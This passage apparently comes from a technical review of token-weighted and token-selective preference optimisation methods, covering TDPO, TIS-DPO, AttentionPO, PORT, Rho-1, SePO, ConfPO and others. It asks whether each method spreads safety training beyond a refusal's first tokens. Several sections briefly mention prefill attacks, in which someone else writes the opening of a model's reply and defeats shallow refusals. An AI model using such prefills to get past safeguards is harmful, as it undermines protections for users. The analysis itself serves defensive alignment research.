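In this loss, $\beta$ and the weights occur only as a product, so multiplying every weight by a constant $c$ is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$. If training starts from the reference model, doubling all the weights doubles every gradient in the first step. Later in training, doubling them can shrink the gradients. In the example above, doubling the equal weights raises the margin to 5.08 and reduces every push to about a sixth of its previous size. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the doubling at the start. Each pair still stops contributing sooner.

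A method can beat DPO because its weights identify the right tokens, or only because their average size has the same effect as a better choice of $\beta$, so comparing methods requires normalised weights. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scales the weights in each response to average one. D²PO does not, and its decay factor of 0.98 per token gives a 325-token response an average weight of about 0.15.

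Normalisation removes only the difference in average weight. Both weightings in the table average one, but one shared factor is 3.5 times the other, because the margin depends on the weights of the tokens whose probabilities have moved. A fair comparison would also tune $\beta$ separately for each method.

A larger weight doesn't necessarily produce a larger final change in a token's probability either. Huang and colleagues derive their loss from an objective in which the weight multiplies the token's KL penalty. At their approximate optimum, the weighted log-ratios of a response add up to its reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A heavily weighted token adds more to this sum for each unit of change in its log-ratio, so its log-ratio can change less. Huang and colleagues see this as a safeguard against overtraining the important tokens. A study of alignment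 depth can therefore reach different conclusions about the same set of weights depending on whether it measures the gradients or the KL curve.

### TDPO and control of divergence

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, TDPO, designed to control how far the model moves from the reference model at each token. Despite its name, TDPO does not weight tokens by importance.

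The method treats writing a response as a series of decisions. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token $z$, and the response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. $Q(s,z)$ is the expected total future reward if the model chooses $z$ and the reference model writes the rest. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the reference model's choices of next token. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, measures how much better $z$ is than the reference model's average choice.

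The training objective is to maximise the expected advantage at each state, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best distribution for this objective is

$$\pi^*(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,z)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

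In plain DPO the corresponding constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two responses. Here it depends on the prefix as well, and the two responses have different prefixes. But $Q$ and $V$ contain the same $\beta \log Z(s)$, so it cancels inside the advantage:

$$A(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)$$

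The probability that a person prefers one response is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two responses' summed advantages. Let $S(y)$ be the sequential KL divergence, the sum of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$ over all positions of a response, and let $u$ be the plain DPO margin. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\log \sigma\bigl(u - \beta\,[S(y^l) - S(y^w)]\bigr)$$

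Lowering this loss tends to raise the divergence on the chosen response, which Zeng and colleagues did not want. Their second version blocks the gradient through $S(y^w)$ and multiplies the bracket by a constant $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5. In both versions, every log-ratio still has a weight of one.

The extra term does change the gradient, and for safety data it does so in an unhelpful direction. For a rejected token with current probability $p$ and reference probability $p_{\text{ref}}$, differentiating the second version's margin gives a logit gradient of size

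$$2\beta\bigl(1 - (1-\alpha)\,p - \alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is DPO, in which the gradient grows as the token becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gave a harmful token probability 0.99 and training has lowered it to 0.5. Without $\beta$ and the shared factor, the gradient's size is 1.0 under DPO and 0.51 under the second version of TDPO. Under the first version it stays at 0.02 however far the probability falls. TDPO therefore keeps the model close to its reference on rejected text, where it must differ from the reference to break off a harmful reply.

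Zeng and colleagues mainly tested whether TDPO improves responses without making them uniform. With Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic HH dialogue data, the second version of TDPO scored 67.3% on their measure of alignment accuracy, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Its responses were also more diverse, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2. Later results are less favourable. *TGDPO* (2025) reports TDPO scores very close to DPO's on three chat benchmarks. Huang and colleagues retrained TDPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got a length-controlled win rate of 37.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 49.0% for DPO.

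### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, weight tokens by importance. They observe that even a good response contains poor tokens, so DPO raises the probability of some tokens it should leave alone. Their ideal dataset would have the same expected reward at every token. They show that the closest such dataset to the real one, measured by KL divergence, has the real distribution divided by an exponential function of each token's reward. They use that function as the weight.

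The token's reward is unknown, so they estimate it with two models. One, $\pi^+$, leans towards good responses, and the other, $\pi^-$, leans towards bad ones:

$$\hat r_t = \log \pi^+(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi^-(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_t = k\, e^{\mu \min(U,\, \max(L,\, \hat r_t))}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response before token $t$, $k = 1$, and the minimum and maximum clamp the estimated reward $\hat r_t$ between $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$. Tokens more likely under the good model than under the bad one get more weight in chosen responses, where $\mu = 1$, and less in rejected responses, where $\mu = -1$. The loss also contains a weighted version of TDPO's divergence term, but removing it changed the safety score by only 1.4 points.

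Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, gives one model two system prompts, one describing it as a harmless assistant and the other as a harmful one. The second fine-tunes one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The third trains one copy with DPO and the other with DPO on swapped labels. With either kind of training, an epoch takes about three times as much compute as it does with plain DPO.

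The table shows how often the classifier Llama Guard judged responses to harmful requests to be safe. PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic HH are the two preference datasets used for training.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B, Anthropic HH | Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B, Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
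| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

Prompting alone gave no consistent gain. On Llama-2-7B, its scores match those the paper reports for TDPO except on win rate, and the match looks like a copying error in one of the two rows. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak result to training responses unlike those the model would write. When they trained on the model's own responses, the prompt version reached 68.3%, against 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for the version with DPO-trained models.

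Neither extra computation nor the scale of the weights explains the large gains. Plain DPO with three epochs reached 79.8% on the first dataset, still 17 points behind the weighted version. The constant $k$ multiplies every weight, so changing it is the same as changing $\beta$, and values of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave 95.8%, 96.7% and 95.2%. Few papers on token weights include this check on scale, which Liu and colleagues present as a test of sensitivity to settings.

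The control with random weights is less useful. It lowered the safe share to 21%, from 74.9% with equal weights, but Liu and colleagues describe drawing the random weights from between $L$ and $U$, which are limits on the estimated reward, not on the weight. If that description is literal, about a quarter of the weights were negative and pushed the model in the wrong direction. A better control would shuffle the estimated weights among the tokens of each response, which would keep their sizes and break only their link to particular words.

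Two other checks suggest that the weights are informative. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the words that made a response harmless. On average, these words ranked at the 88th percentile by weight when the weights were estimated with DPO-trained models, the 78th with fine-tuned models and the 69th with prompts. The three methods ranked in the same order on safety. When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels of 20% of the training pairs, DPO's safety score fell by 9.2 points and that of the best version of TIS-DPO fell by 3.5.

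Liu and colleagues also averaged the weights by position. In long responses, both chosen and rejected, the weights rise towards the end. They treat this rise as a bias, though it might be welcome to someone hoping to spread alignment. They suspect that the DPO-trained models give stronger signals once they have more context, and propose multiplying the weights by an exponential decay to correct the bias. The averages should be read with some care, since only long responses have late positions.

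The clamp also allows larger weights for chosen tokens (0.61 to 4.48) than for rejected tokens (0.22 to 1.65). If the rejected response is harmful and the chosen one is a refusal, the most harmful words can have a weight of at most 1.65, while the most characteristic words of the refusal can reach 4.48. The harmful prefixes that a model has to learn to leave are all in the rejected response, so their weights are limited to the lower range.

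### Weights from hidden states and attention

Training two extra models is expensive, so other methods take the weights from the model's own internal states. OTPO, which Meng Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, is based on optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two collections of points. The points here are tokens, represented by their hidden states, and the cost of a match is the Euclidean distance between them. For hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, the general problem is to find the amounts $\Gamma_{ij} \ge 0$ that minimise

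$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

subject to conditions on how much each token must match in total. If those totals had to be equal, the matching could not single out any token, so a weight based on them needs looser conditions.

OTPO needs no extra model. Huang and colleagues reran it with its original settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found small gains over DPO on two of three chat benchmarks. They do not report where its weights fall along the response or any safety results for it.

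Their own method, AttentionPO (May 2026), asks the reference model to judge the two responses. The model reads both and answers with a single token, "A" or "B". The weights come from how strongly that verdict token attends to each token of the responses. Huang and colleagues use the last layer, average over its attention heads, and repeat the procedure with the responses in the other order. If $\bar{A}_t$ is the resulting attention to token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, its weight is

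$$w_t = T\,\frac{\bar{A}_t}{\sum_s \bar{A}_s}$$

This costs two extra forward passes per pair.

The formula alone would weight the first few tokens heavily. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first token received on average 8.25% of the attention to a response, the second 2.11% and the third 1.55%. An equal share in a response of average length would be about 0.3%. Language models often attend heavily to the first token regardless of its content, so Huang and colleagues reset its weight to one and rescale the others. The second and third tokens still have high weights, though very short responses probably inflate these averages.

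The training data consisted of about 60,000 preference pairs covering general instructions. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rates on AlpacaEval (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, and its score out of ten on MT-Bench.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| OTPO | 51.3% | 6.91 | 52.6% |
| AttentionPO | 60.8% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
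| First token's attention restored | 61.1% | 6.93 | 51.6% |
| Attention combined across all layers | 54.8% | 6.71 | 48.2% |
| Importance scores written by the model | 58.0% | 6.89 | 61.4% |
| Attention from a weaker model | 48.5% | 6.99 | 45.7% |

AttentionPO beats DPO by a large margin on AlpacaEval here, but is slightly behind it on Arena-Hard. The pattern was reversed on a version of Llama 3 that had received only supervised fine-tuning, where AttentionPO scored 21.6% against DPO's 22.9% on AlpacaEval and 49.7% against 38.5% on Arena-Hard.

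The ablations give some evidence that the choice of weights matters. Training with attention weights from the weaker, supervised-only model gave lower scores than DPO on two benchmarks, while attention weights from the stronger model improved the weaker model on the same two. Importance scores written out by the model gave the best Arena-Hard result even though it produced usable scores for only about 10,000 pairs, but that run also trained for five epochs instead of one. None of the runs used random or shuffled weights.

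Restoring the first token's attention hardly changed the AlpacaEval score, so these benchmarks give little evidence about whether that token has too much weight. Another ablation dropped the factor $T$, so that the weights in each response added up to one. Huang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2 to compensate. For a response of average length, this leaves $\beta$ times the average weight almost unchanged, at 0.0056, but the Arena-Hard score still fell to 44.6%. The remaining difference is that long responses no longer had more total weight than short ones, so it can matter whether one normalises by the average or by the sum.

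The weights are concentrated. After the reset, the largest weight in a response averaged about 9% of the total for the stronger model and 12% for the weaker one. If one token in a 357-token response has 9% and the others share the rest equally, the effective token count of the weights alone drops from 357 to about 95. The tokens with the highest weights were mostly words that express a verdict or a negation, such as "Yes", "No", "False" and "doesn". In a refusal, such words tend to come at the start. Huang and colleagues did not test safety, so whether these words also get the highest weights in safety data is an open question.

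### Weights for noisy labels

PORT uses weights for yet another purpose. Preference data contain mistakes, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, wanted training to rely less on tokens where a wrong label would do the most damage. They derive an upper bound on how far wrong labels can shift the average gradient. The weights that minimise the bound are proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta \delta_t\|\bigr)$$

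where $\eta$ is the probability that the pair's label is wrong, $\delta_t$ is now the chosen token's log-ratio minus the rejected token's at the same position, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. A pair with doubtful labels and large gradients gets small weights.

Nobody knows $\eta$ during training, and per-token gradients are expensive. PORT therefore ranks all token probabilities in the batch from 0 to 1 and compares the rank of the chosen token, $F^w_t$, with the rank of the rejected one, $F^l_t$:

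$$w_t = \gamma \exp\bigl(-\rho\,(F^l_t - F^w_t)\bigr)$$

The ranks come from probabilities that DPO already computes, so PORT needs no extra forward or backward pass. But the rank difference is only a rough substitute for the quantity in the derivation. Across 8,752 tokens, the two had a correlation of 0.45, so the rank difference accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It also compares tokens by position alone, although the fortieth token of a refusal is usually unrelated to the fortieth token of a harmful answer.

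The derivation requires the weights to average one, but PORT does not enforce this. With the chosen settings, $\rho = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. Because scaling all the weights is equivalent to scaling $\beta$, PORT is close to DPO with $\beta$ raised from 0.1 to about 0.15, plus modest variation between tokens, while the baselines used $\beta = 0.1$.

Zhu and colleagues' search over settings suggests that the scale $\gamma$ matters more than $\rho$. They measured how much more probable the chosen response was than the rejected one on held-out pairs. At $\rho = 0.3$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased this measure from 0.092 to 0.309. At $\gamma = 1.5$, it stayed between 0.265 and 0.309 as $\rho$ varied between 0.1 and 0.5. The search did not include $\rho = 0$, which would have given every token the same weight and shown what the token weights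 add.

The main experiments deliberately flipped some training labels. With 30% flipped on the AlpacaFarm instruction data, Llama-2-7B trained with PORT had a win rate of 67.6% against the supervised model, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, which selects training examples batch by batch. On Qwen3-4B, PORT and SamS were level. An ablation on a much smaller model showed that the ranks need several pairs to be useful, as the win rate rose from 39.1% with one pair per batch to 42.8% with four and 44.3% with sixteen.

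To test safety, Zhu and colleagues trained on the harmlessness part of Anthropic HH and used a classifier to judge one response to each of 100 prompts.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 54% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 53% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 48% | 53% |

The lead over the best alternative is two responses in each of the first two rows and five in the last. With 100 prompts, that could easily be chance. The advantage over DPO is more convincing, but the classifier only detects harm, so it doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failure to answer. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in. The PORT model replied with a long story about Mother's Day, which the classifier counted as harmless.

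Zhu and colleagues don't report the weights by position, but the formula allows some predictions for safety data. If a model still tends to comply, "Sure" ranks high and "I" ranks low at the first position, so PORT gives that position less weight than later ones where the ranks are similar. This would shift a little of the signal away from the opening. The shift is poorly justified here, because PORT treats a probable rejected token as a sign of a wrong label, when in a correctly labelled safety pair it means the model has something to learn.

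### How much the signal could move

The limits on the token weights in TIS-DPO and PORT cap how far each method can spread the gradient. Within a single response, the largest weight can be at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the smallest in TIS-DPO, and at most $e^{0.6}$ (about 1.8) times in PORT. The logit gradients of an unlikely token and a token with a probability of 0.99 can differ by a factor of nearly 100, which is far too large a gap for either method to close.

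But late tokens may not be that predictable. If their probabilities are around 0.5, as Lyu and colleagues measured, the gap is only a factor of about two, and TIS-DPO's weights are large enough to reverse it. Its weights also rise along the response, so it seems the most likely of these methods to spread the signal. Whether it does so in practice depends on which tokens get the large weights. Comparing the effective token count before and after weighting would settle that and would take little computation.

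A better opening could account for all of TIS-DPO's gain, and the safety results can't rule this out. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues let the model write its own reply from the first token, and there are no published results on prefilled replies for any method in this section. Prefilled tests matter because Llama-2-7B-Chat also looked safe until someone else wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

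## Training on selected tokens only

Token selection is the bluntest form of reweighting. If $c_t$ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one, the loss for supervised fine-tuning becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Preference losses apply the same mask to log-ratios or log-probabilities. A selection method needs a score for ranking tokens and a fraction to keep. It can pick the tokens once before training or again at every step, and its divisor $D$ can count all the tokens or only the kept ones.

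If a method keeps 30% of the tokens, dividing by the number of kept tokens instead of the total gives each kept token 3.3 times the weight. In DPO, this has the same effect as raising $\beta$.

Researchers designed most selection rules to remove noise from training and tested them on chat and mathematics. The evidence about alignment depth is therefore indirect, and comes from the rules' formulas and a little data on which tokens they keep.

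### Comparing two models

The idea came from pretraining. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while the small model TinyLlama-1.1B trained on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of the held-out tokens. It was already low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

Their method, Rho-1, first trains a separate scoring model on a small, carefully chosen dataset. A token's score is its excess loss, which is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the scoring model:

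$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{score}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

A token scores high when the scoring model predicts it well and the model in training does not. Rho-1 ranks the tokens in each batch, keeps the top 60% (70% for the larger Mistral-7B) and divides the loss by the number kept. TinyLlama trained this way averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine sets of maths and science questions, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. Mistral-7B averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

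Much of that gain probably came from the curated data behind the scoring model. When Lin, Gou and colleagues trained the scoring model on the same web pages instead, the best version improved TinyLlama's average on six benchmarks by only 3.3 points. These versions also used different scores, so the smaller gain may not be due to the data alone.

A token can have high loss but no excess loss. Suppose a scoring model trained on refusals and a base model both split their probability evenly between "help" and "assist". Either word has a sizeable gradient in SFT, but its excess loss is zero, so the rule drops it. If the scoring model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.02, the excess loss is 3.8. On ordinary refusals, Rho-1's score would therefore filter out choices of phrasing and keep the opening.

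Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, used nearly the same score in DPO. For a chosen token, the score in Selective-DPO is

$$s_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and for a rejected token it has the opposite sign. The method keeps the top 40% of tokens and adds up their log-ratios without dividing by the number kept. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard for two models of undisclosed origin.

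| Training | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| DPO | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| Selective-DPO, reference of the same size | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Selective-DPO, much larger reference | 22.5% | 26.9% |

The larger reference model accounts for more of the improvement than token selection does. With the large reference, the 0.5B model scored 19.3% when Dong kept 80% of the tokens, 5.9 points above DPO. Keeping 40% raised the score by another 3.2 points, but keeping 20% lowered it to 18.7%. The differences between fractions may partly reflect the scale of the margin, because keeping fewer tokens shrinks the margin if the divisor stays the same. Varying $\beta$ with the fraction fixed moved the score between 17.9% and 22.5%, a wider range than varying the fraction did.

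Selective-DPO could spread the training signal if the reference were the model's own starting point. A chosen token's score is its log-ratio with the sign reversed, and a rejected token's score is the log-ratio itself, so the highest scores go to the tokens that training has moved least in the right direction. In the earlier pair "I cannot help" and "Sure here is", training had moved "I", "cannot" and "Sure", while "help", "here" and "is" still had log-ratios of zero. Keeping the top-scoring half would select those last three tokens. The factor shared by the pair would return from 0.073 to 0.5, so the push on each selected token would be about seven times as large as in plain DPO.

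At any one step, this moves the signal without spreading it, and the effective token count falls from 3.6 to 2.8. But the ranking shifts as the tokens' log-ratios change, so the signal could reach most of the response over many steps. The first step would need a different selection rule, since every log-ratio starts at zero.

The results in the table come from reference models that differ from the starting model, so the score depends on what the reference has learned and the trained model has not. If the reference has shallow alignment, the largest gaps between the two models on safety data will tend to be at the opening of the response.

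SePO, a method that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, introduced, has a similar weakness. It trains a small "oracle" model with DPO and scores each token by how far that training moved it:

$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Before the main training begins, SePO keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. If $K^w$ and $K^l$ are these two sets, the loss is

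$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{|K^w|}\sum_{t \in K^w} \log \pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t}) - \frac{\gamma}{|K^l|}\sum_{t \in K^l} \log \pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale. It divides by the number of kept tokens and needs no reference model.

The argument for the score relies on DPO's exact optimum, where a token's log-ratio is proportional to roughly how much the token changes the expected reward of the finished response. This quantity is similar to the change in expected harm in Young's analysis. But the DPO loss depends only on the sum of the log-ratios in each response. With one pair per prompt, many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit the data about equally well, so the oracle's division need not be the right one. If DPO mainly changes the probabilities the oracle gives to opening tokens, SePO will rank those tokens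 highly.

Yang, Liu and colleagues trained the oracle on about 61,000 preference pairs and then used it to train several larger models. On AlpacaEval 2 with length correction, LLaMA2-Chat-7B won 14.4% of comparisons after SePO and 7.8% after DPO. It won 13.6% after SimPO, which is the more relevant comparison because SimPO's loss also averages log-probabilities without a reference model but uses every token.

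LLaMA2-Chat-7B had a win rate of 8.4% when training kept 10% of the tokens in both responses, 14.8% when it kept 50%, and about 14.7% when it kept more. On these data, training could drop half the tokens without lowering the win rate, but dropping them barely raised it.

Selection helped more when the data were poor. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on an older, lower-quality preference dataset. DPO lowered its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. SePO did less well on mathematics and coding, possibly because skipping tokens breaks up chains of reasoning.

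The best settings for chat could be bad for safety. In four of five tests on a small chat model, raising the share of tokens used in rejected responses from 10% to 90% lowered performance. In safety data, keeping only 10% of these tokens would remove most of the terms that lower the probability of continuing a harmful response.

### Looking for the token that decides the outcome

A more direct way to find important tokens is to test whether they change the result. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B's wrong solutions to maths problems and sampled 64 completions after every token. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no completion reached the right answer, provided that fewer than 5% did after any later token. They found a critical token in 99 of 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and in all 100 wrong solutions to problems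 from MATH, a harder set. When they made the model choose a different token at that point, about 30% of single attempts reached the right answer.

In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token was not the one human annotators had marked as the error. In the MATH solutions, the critical token came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times.

Sampling at every token is expensive, so Lin, Liang and colleagues estimate the critical tokens with two models, one trained on correct solutions and the other on incorrect ones. If $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities that these models give a token, its score at the setting used in the experiments is

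$$s_t = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{P^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^2}{P^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $Z$ makes the scores of all possible next tokens add up to one. The resulting method, cDPO, multiplies each log-ratio in the rejected response by $1 - s_t$ and leaves the chosen response alone. These weights are continuous, so cDPO is a soft version of selection and no token's weight is exactly zero or one.

Suppose the next word can only be "owed" or "paid". The model trained on correct solutions gives "owed" a probability of 0.3, and the other model gives it 0.6. The score of "owed" is 0.11 and its weight is 0.89. If both models gave it 0.3, its weight would still be 0.70. Whenever the two models agree on the probability of every possible next token, the weight is $1 - P^+$, which is a focal weight with $a = 1$. The estimate therefore mixes a token's effect on the answer with how surprising the token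 is, and gives fairly high weights to surprising tokens that have no effect.

Averaged over three models, cDPO scored 77.2% on GSM8K, compared with 70.5% for DPO and 75.4% for RPO, a version of DPO with an added term to raise the probability of the chosen response. On 500 problems from MATH, the averages were 33.4% for cDPO, 32.3% for RPO and 29.4% for DPO. Lin, Liang and colleagues doubled cDPO's learning rate to compensate for its smaller weights. A control with shuffled weights would show how much of the small gain over RPO depends on finding the right tokens.

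Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, used supervised fine-tuning and tested correct solutions instead of wrong ones. They had each model solve the GSM8K training problems by always choosing its most probable token. At every position in a correct solution, they substituted the second and third most probable tokens in turn and let the model finish the solution each time. If $F(\tilde y_t^{(j)})$ is 1 when the solution with the $j$-th choice at position $t$ still reaches the right answer and 0 when it does not, the mask is

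$$c_t = \bigl(1 - F(\tilde y_t^{(2)})\bigr)\bigl(1 - F(\tilde y_t^{(3)})\bigr)$$

So training keeps a token only if both substitutions make the answer wrong. The method, Critical Token Fine-Tuning, fixes this selection before training and divides the loss by the number of critical tokens in the whole dataset. Batching the completions cut the time needed to check 1,000 solutions for Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3 hours to half an hour on eight A100 processors.

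The table shows average accuracy on eleven maths benchmarks. The entropy and attention columns show results for methods that keep the same fraction of tokens but choose them differently. The entropy method keeps the tokens where the model is least certain, and the attention method keeps those that receive the most attention.

| Model | Critical tokens | SFT on all tokens | By entropy | By attention | Critical Token Fine-Tuning |
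|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 61.1% | 60.7% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 38.7% | 37.8% | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 38.6% | 42.3% |

This comparison is stronger evidence than those for cDPO or Selective-DPO because the fractions were matched, although the gain on Llama was small. The method also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on medical exam questions from 46.4% to 49.8%.

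The critical tokens were, on average, about as probable as the other tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B's solutions the average probabilities were 0.905 for critical tokens and 0.904 for the others, and the two averages were also very close for Llama. Numbers made up more than 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half for Llama. Training only on numbers, critical or not, gave Qwen2.5-7B part of the gain but left Llama well below ordinary SFT.

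The same test would probably select very few late tokens in refusals if a harm classifier replaced the answer check. Replacing "help" with "assist" after "I cannot" leaves the reply a refusal, so "help" isn't critical. Replacing the opening "I" with "Sure" could produce a harmful answer, which would count towards marking "I" as critical. But if the model's second choice is "Sorry", the reply stays safe and "I" isn't critical either. A model with several ways to begin a refusal might therefore have no critical tokens in its reply, even though a prefill can still defeat the refusal.

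Selecting tokens by their effect on the outcome can pick out late tokens only if something late in the response can still change that outcome. Almost any calculation in a worked solution can, but the first few words of an ordinary refusal usually decide the outcome, as Young's harm horizon suggests. The test would be more useful on a reply that begins harmfully and then stops, because it could identify the token where the model changes course.

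### Keeping the tokens the model finds unlikely

ConfPO needs neither a second model nor extra completions. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, keep a token if its current probability is no higher than the average for its response:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{s=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

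The rest of the loss follows SimPO and is divided by the number of kept tokens. Because the rule uses current probabilities, the selection changes during training. The share of tokens selected began at about 40% and rose to 45% for Mistral-7B and 49% for Llama-3-8B.

Yoon and colleagues chose this rule after measuring parameter gradients token by token. A small minority of tokens had far larger gradients than the rest, and most of these had low probabilities. ConfPO deliberately keeps the tokens that already had the largest gradients. Training only on the high-probability tokens did not improve chat quality and sometimes made it worse.

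The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both models had received only supervised fine-tuning before this training.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, all tokens | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Same share of tokens, chosen at random | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| ConfPO | 28.9% | 28.3% |

The gains over SimPO are small. Without the length correction, Llama's win rate rose much more, from 25.7% to 32.7%, but its responses also became about 50% longer. The random selection is more informative because it did worse than training on every token. On these data, dropping tokens was therefore harmful in itself, and ConfPO's choice of tokens more than made up for the loss. Applying the rule to DPO gave larger gains, from 18.1% to 23.3% on Mistral and from 25.4% to 29.4% on Llama.

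As with D²PO, chat benchmarks can't show whether the high-probability tokens that ConfPO drops matter after a harmful prefill.

### Where the selected tokens lie

On the 325-token refusal used earlier, ConfPO would keep only the first two tokens, "I" and "cannot", which would concentrate the gradient about as much as possible. All later tokens had a probability of 0.99, above the average of 0.985, so ConfPO would drop them.

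| Tokens kept | Effective token count | Share of "I" and "cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| All 325 | 16 | 34% |
| Those with below-average probability | 1.9 | 100% |
| The least likely 30% | 4.8 | 64% |
| All except "I" and "cannot" | 323 | 0% |

Selecting a fixed fraction of tokens limits the damage, because 30% of this refusal is 98 tokens, most of which must come from later in the response. The last row has by far the highest count, but it is useless as safety training because no term trains the model to start refusing.

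Real refusals probably have more uncertain tokens after the opening. If later probabilities average around 0.5, as Lyu and colleagues measured, many tokens throughout the response will fall below the average, so ConfPO will keep them. On general preference data, Yoon and colleagues found that the selected tokens were spread about evenly over the length of both chosen and rejected responses throughout training.

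That result makes it unlikely that selecting surprising tokens always means selecting the opening. But the measurement used relative positions, and 5% of a 300-token response is 15 tokens, so averaging could easily hide a sharp peak over the first three or four. The data were also general instructions, where an answer contains many real choices after its first words. And even if the selected tokens are evenly spread, the gradient may not be, because the least likely tokens still contribute the largest gradients.

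Updating the selection during training can shift the gradient's concentration to later tokens in a response. Suppose training has raised "I" to 0.95 and "cannot" to 0.97 in "I cannot help with that." and left the other probabilities unchanged. The average is now 0.955, so ConfPO drops "cannot" and keeps "I", "help" and "with". Half of the summed gradient norm now comes from "help". SePO's selection stays fixed however much the model has already learned from the selected tokens.

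Ranking tokens across a batch, as Rho-1 does, also risks dropping every token of a short refusal that the model has nearly learned, if tokens from a harder example in the same batch rank higher. Ranking within each response guarantees that some tokens from every response are kept.

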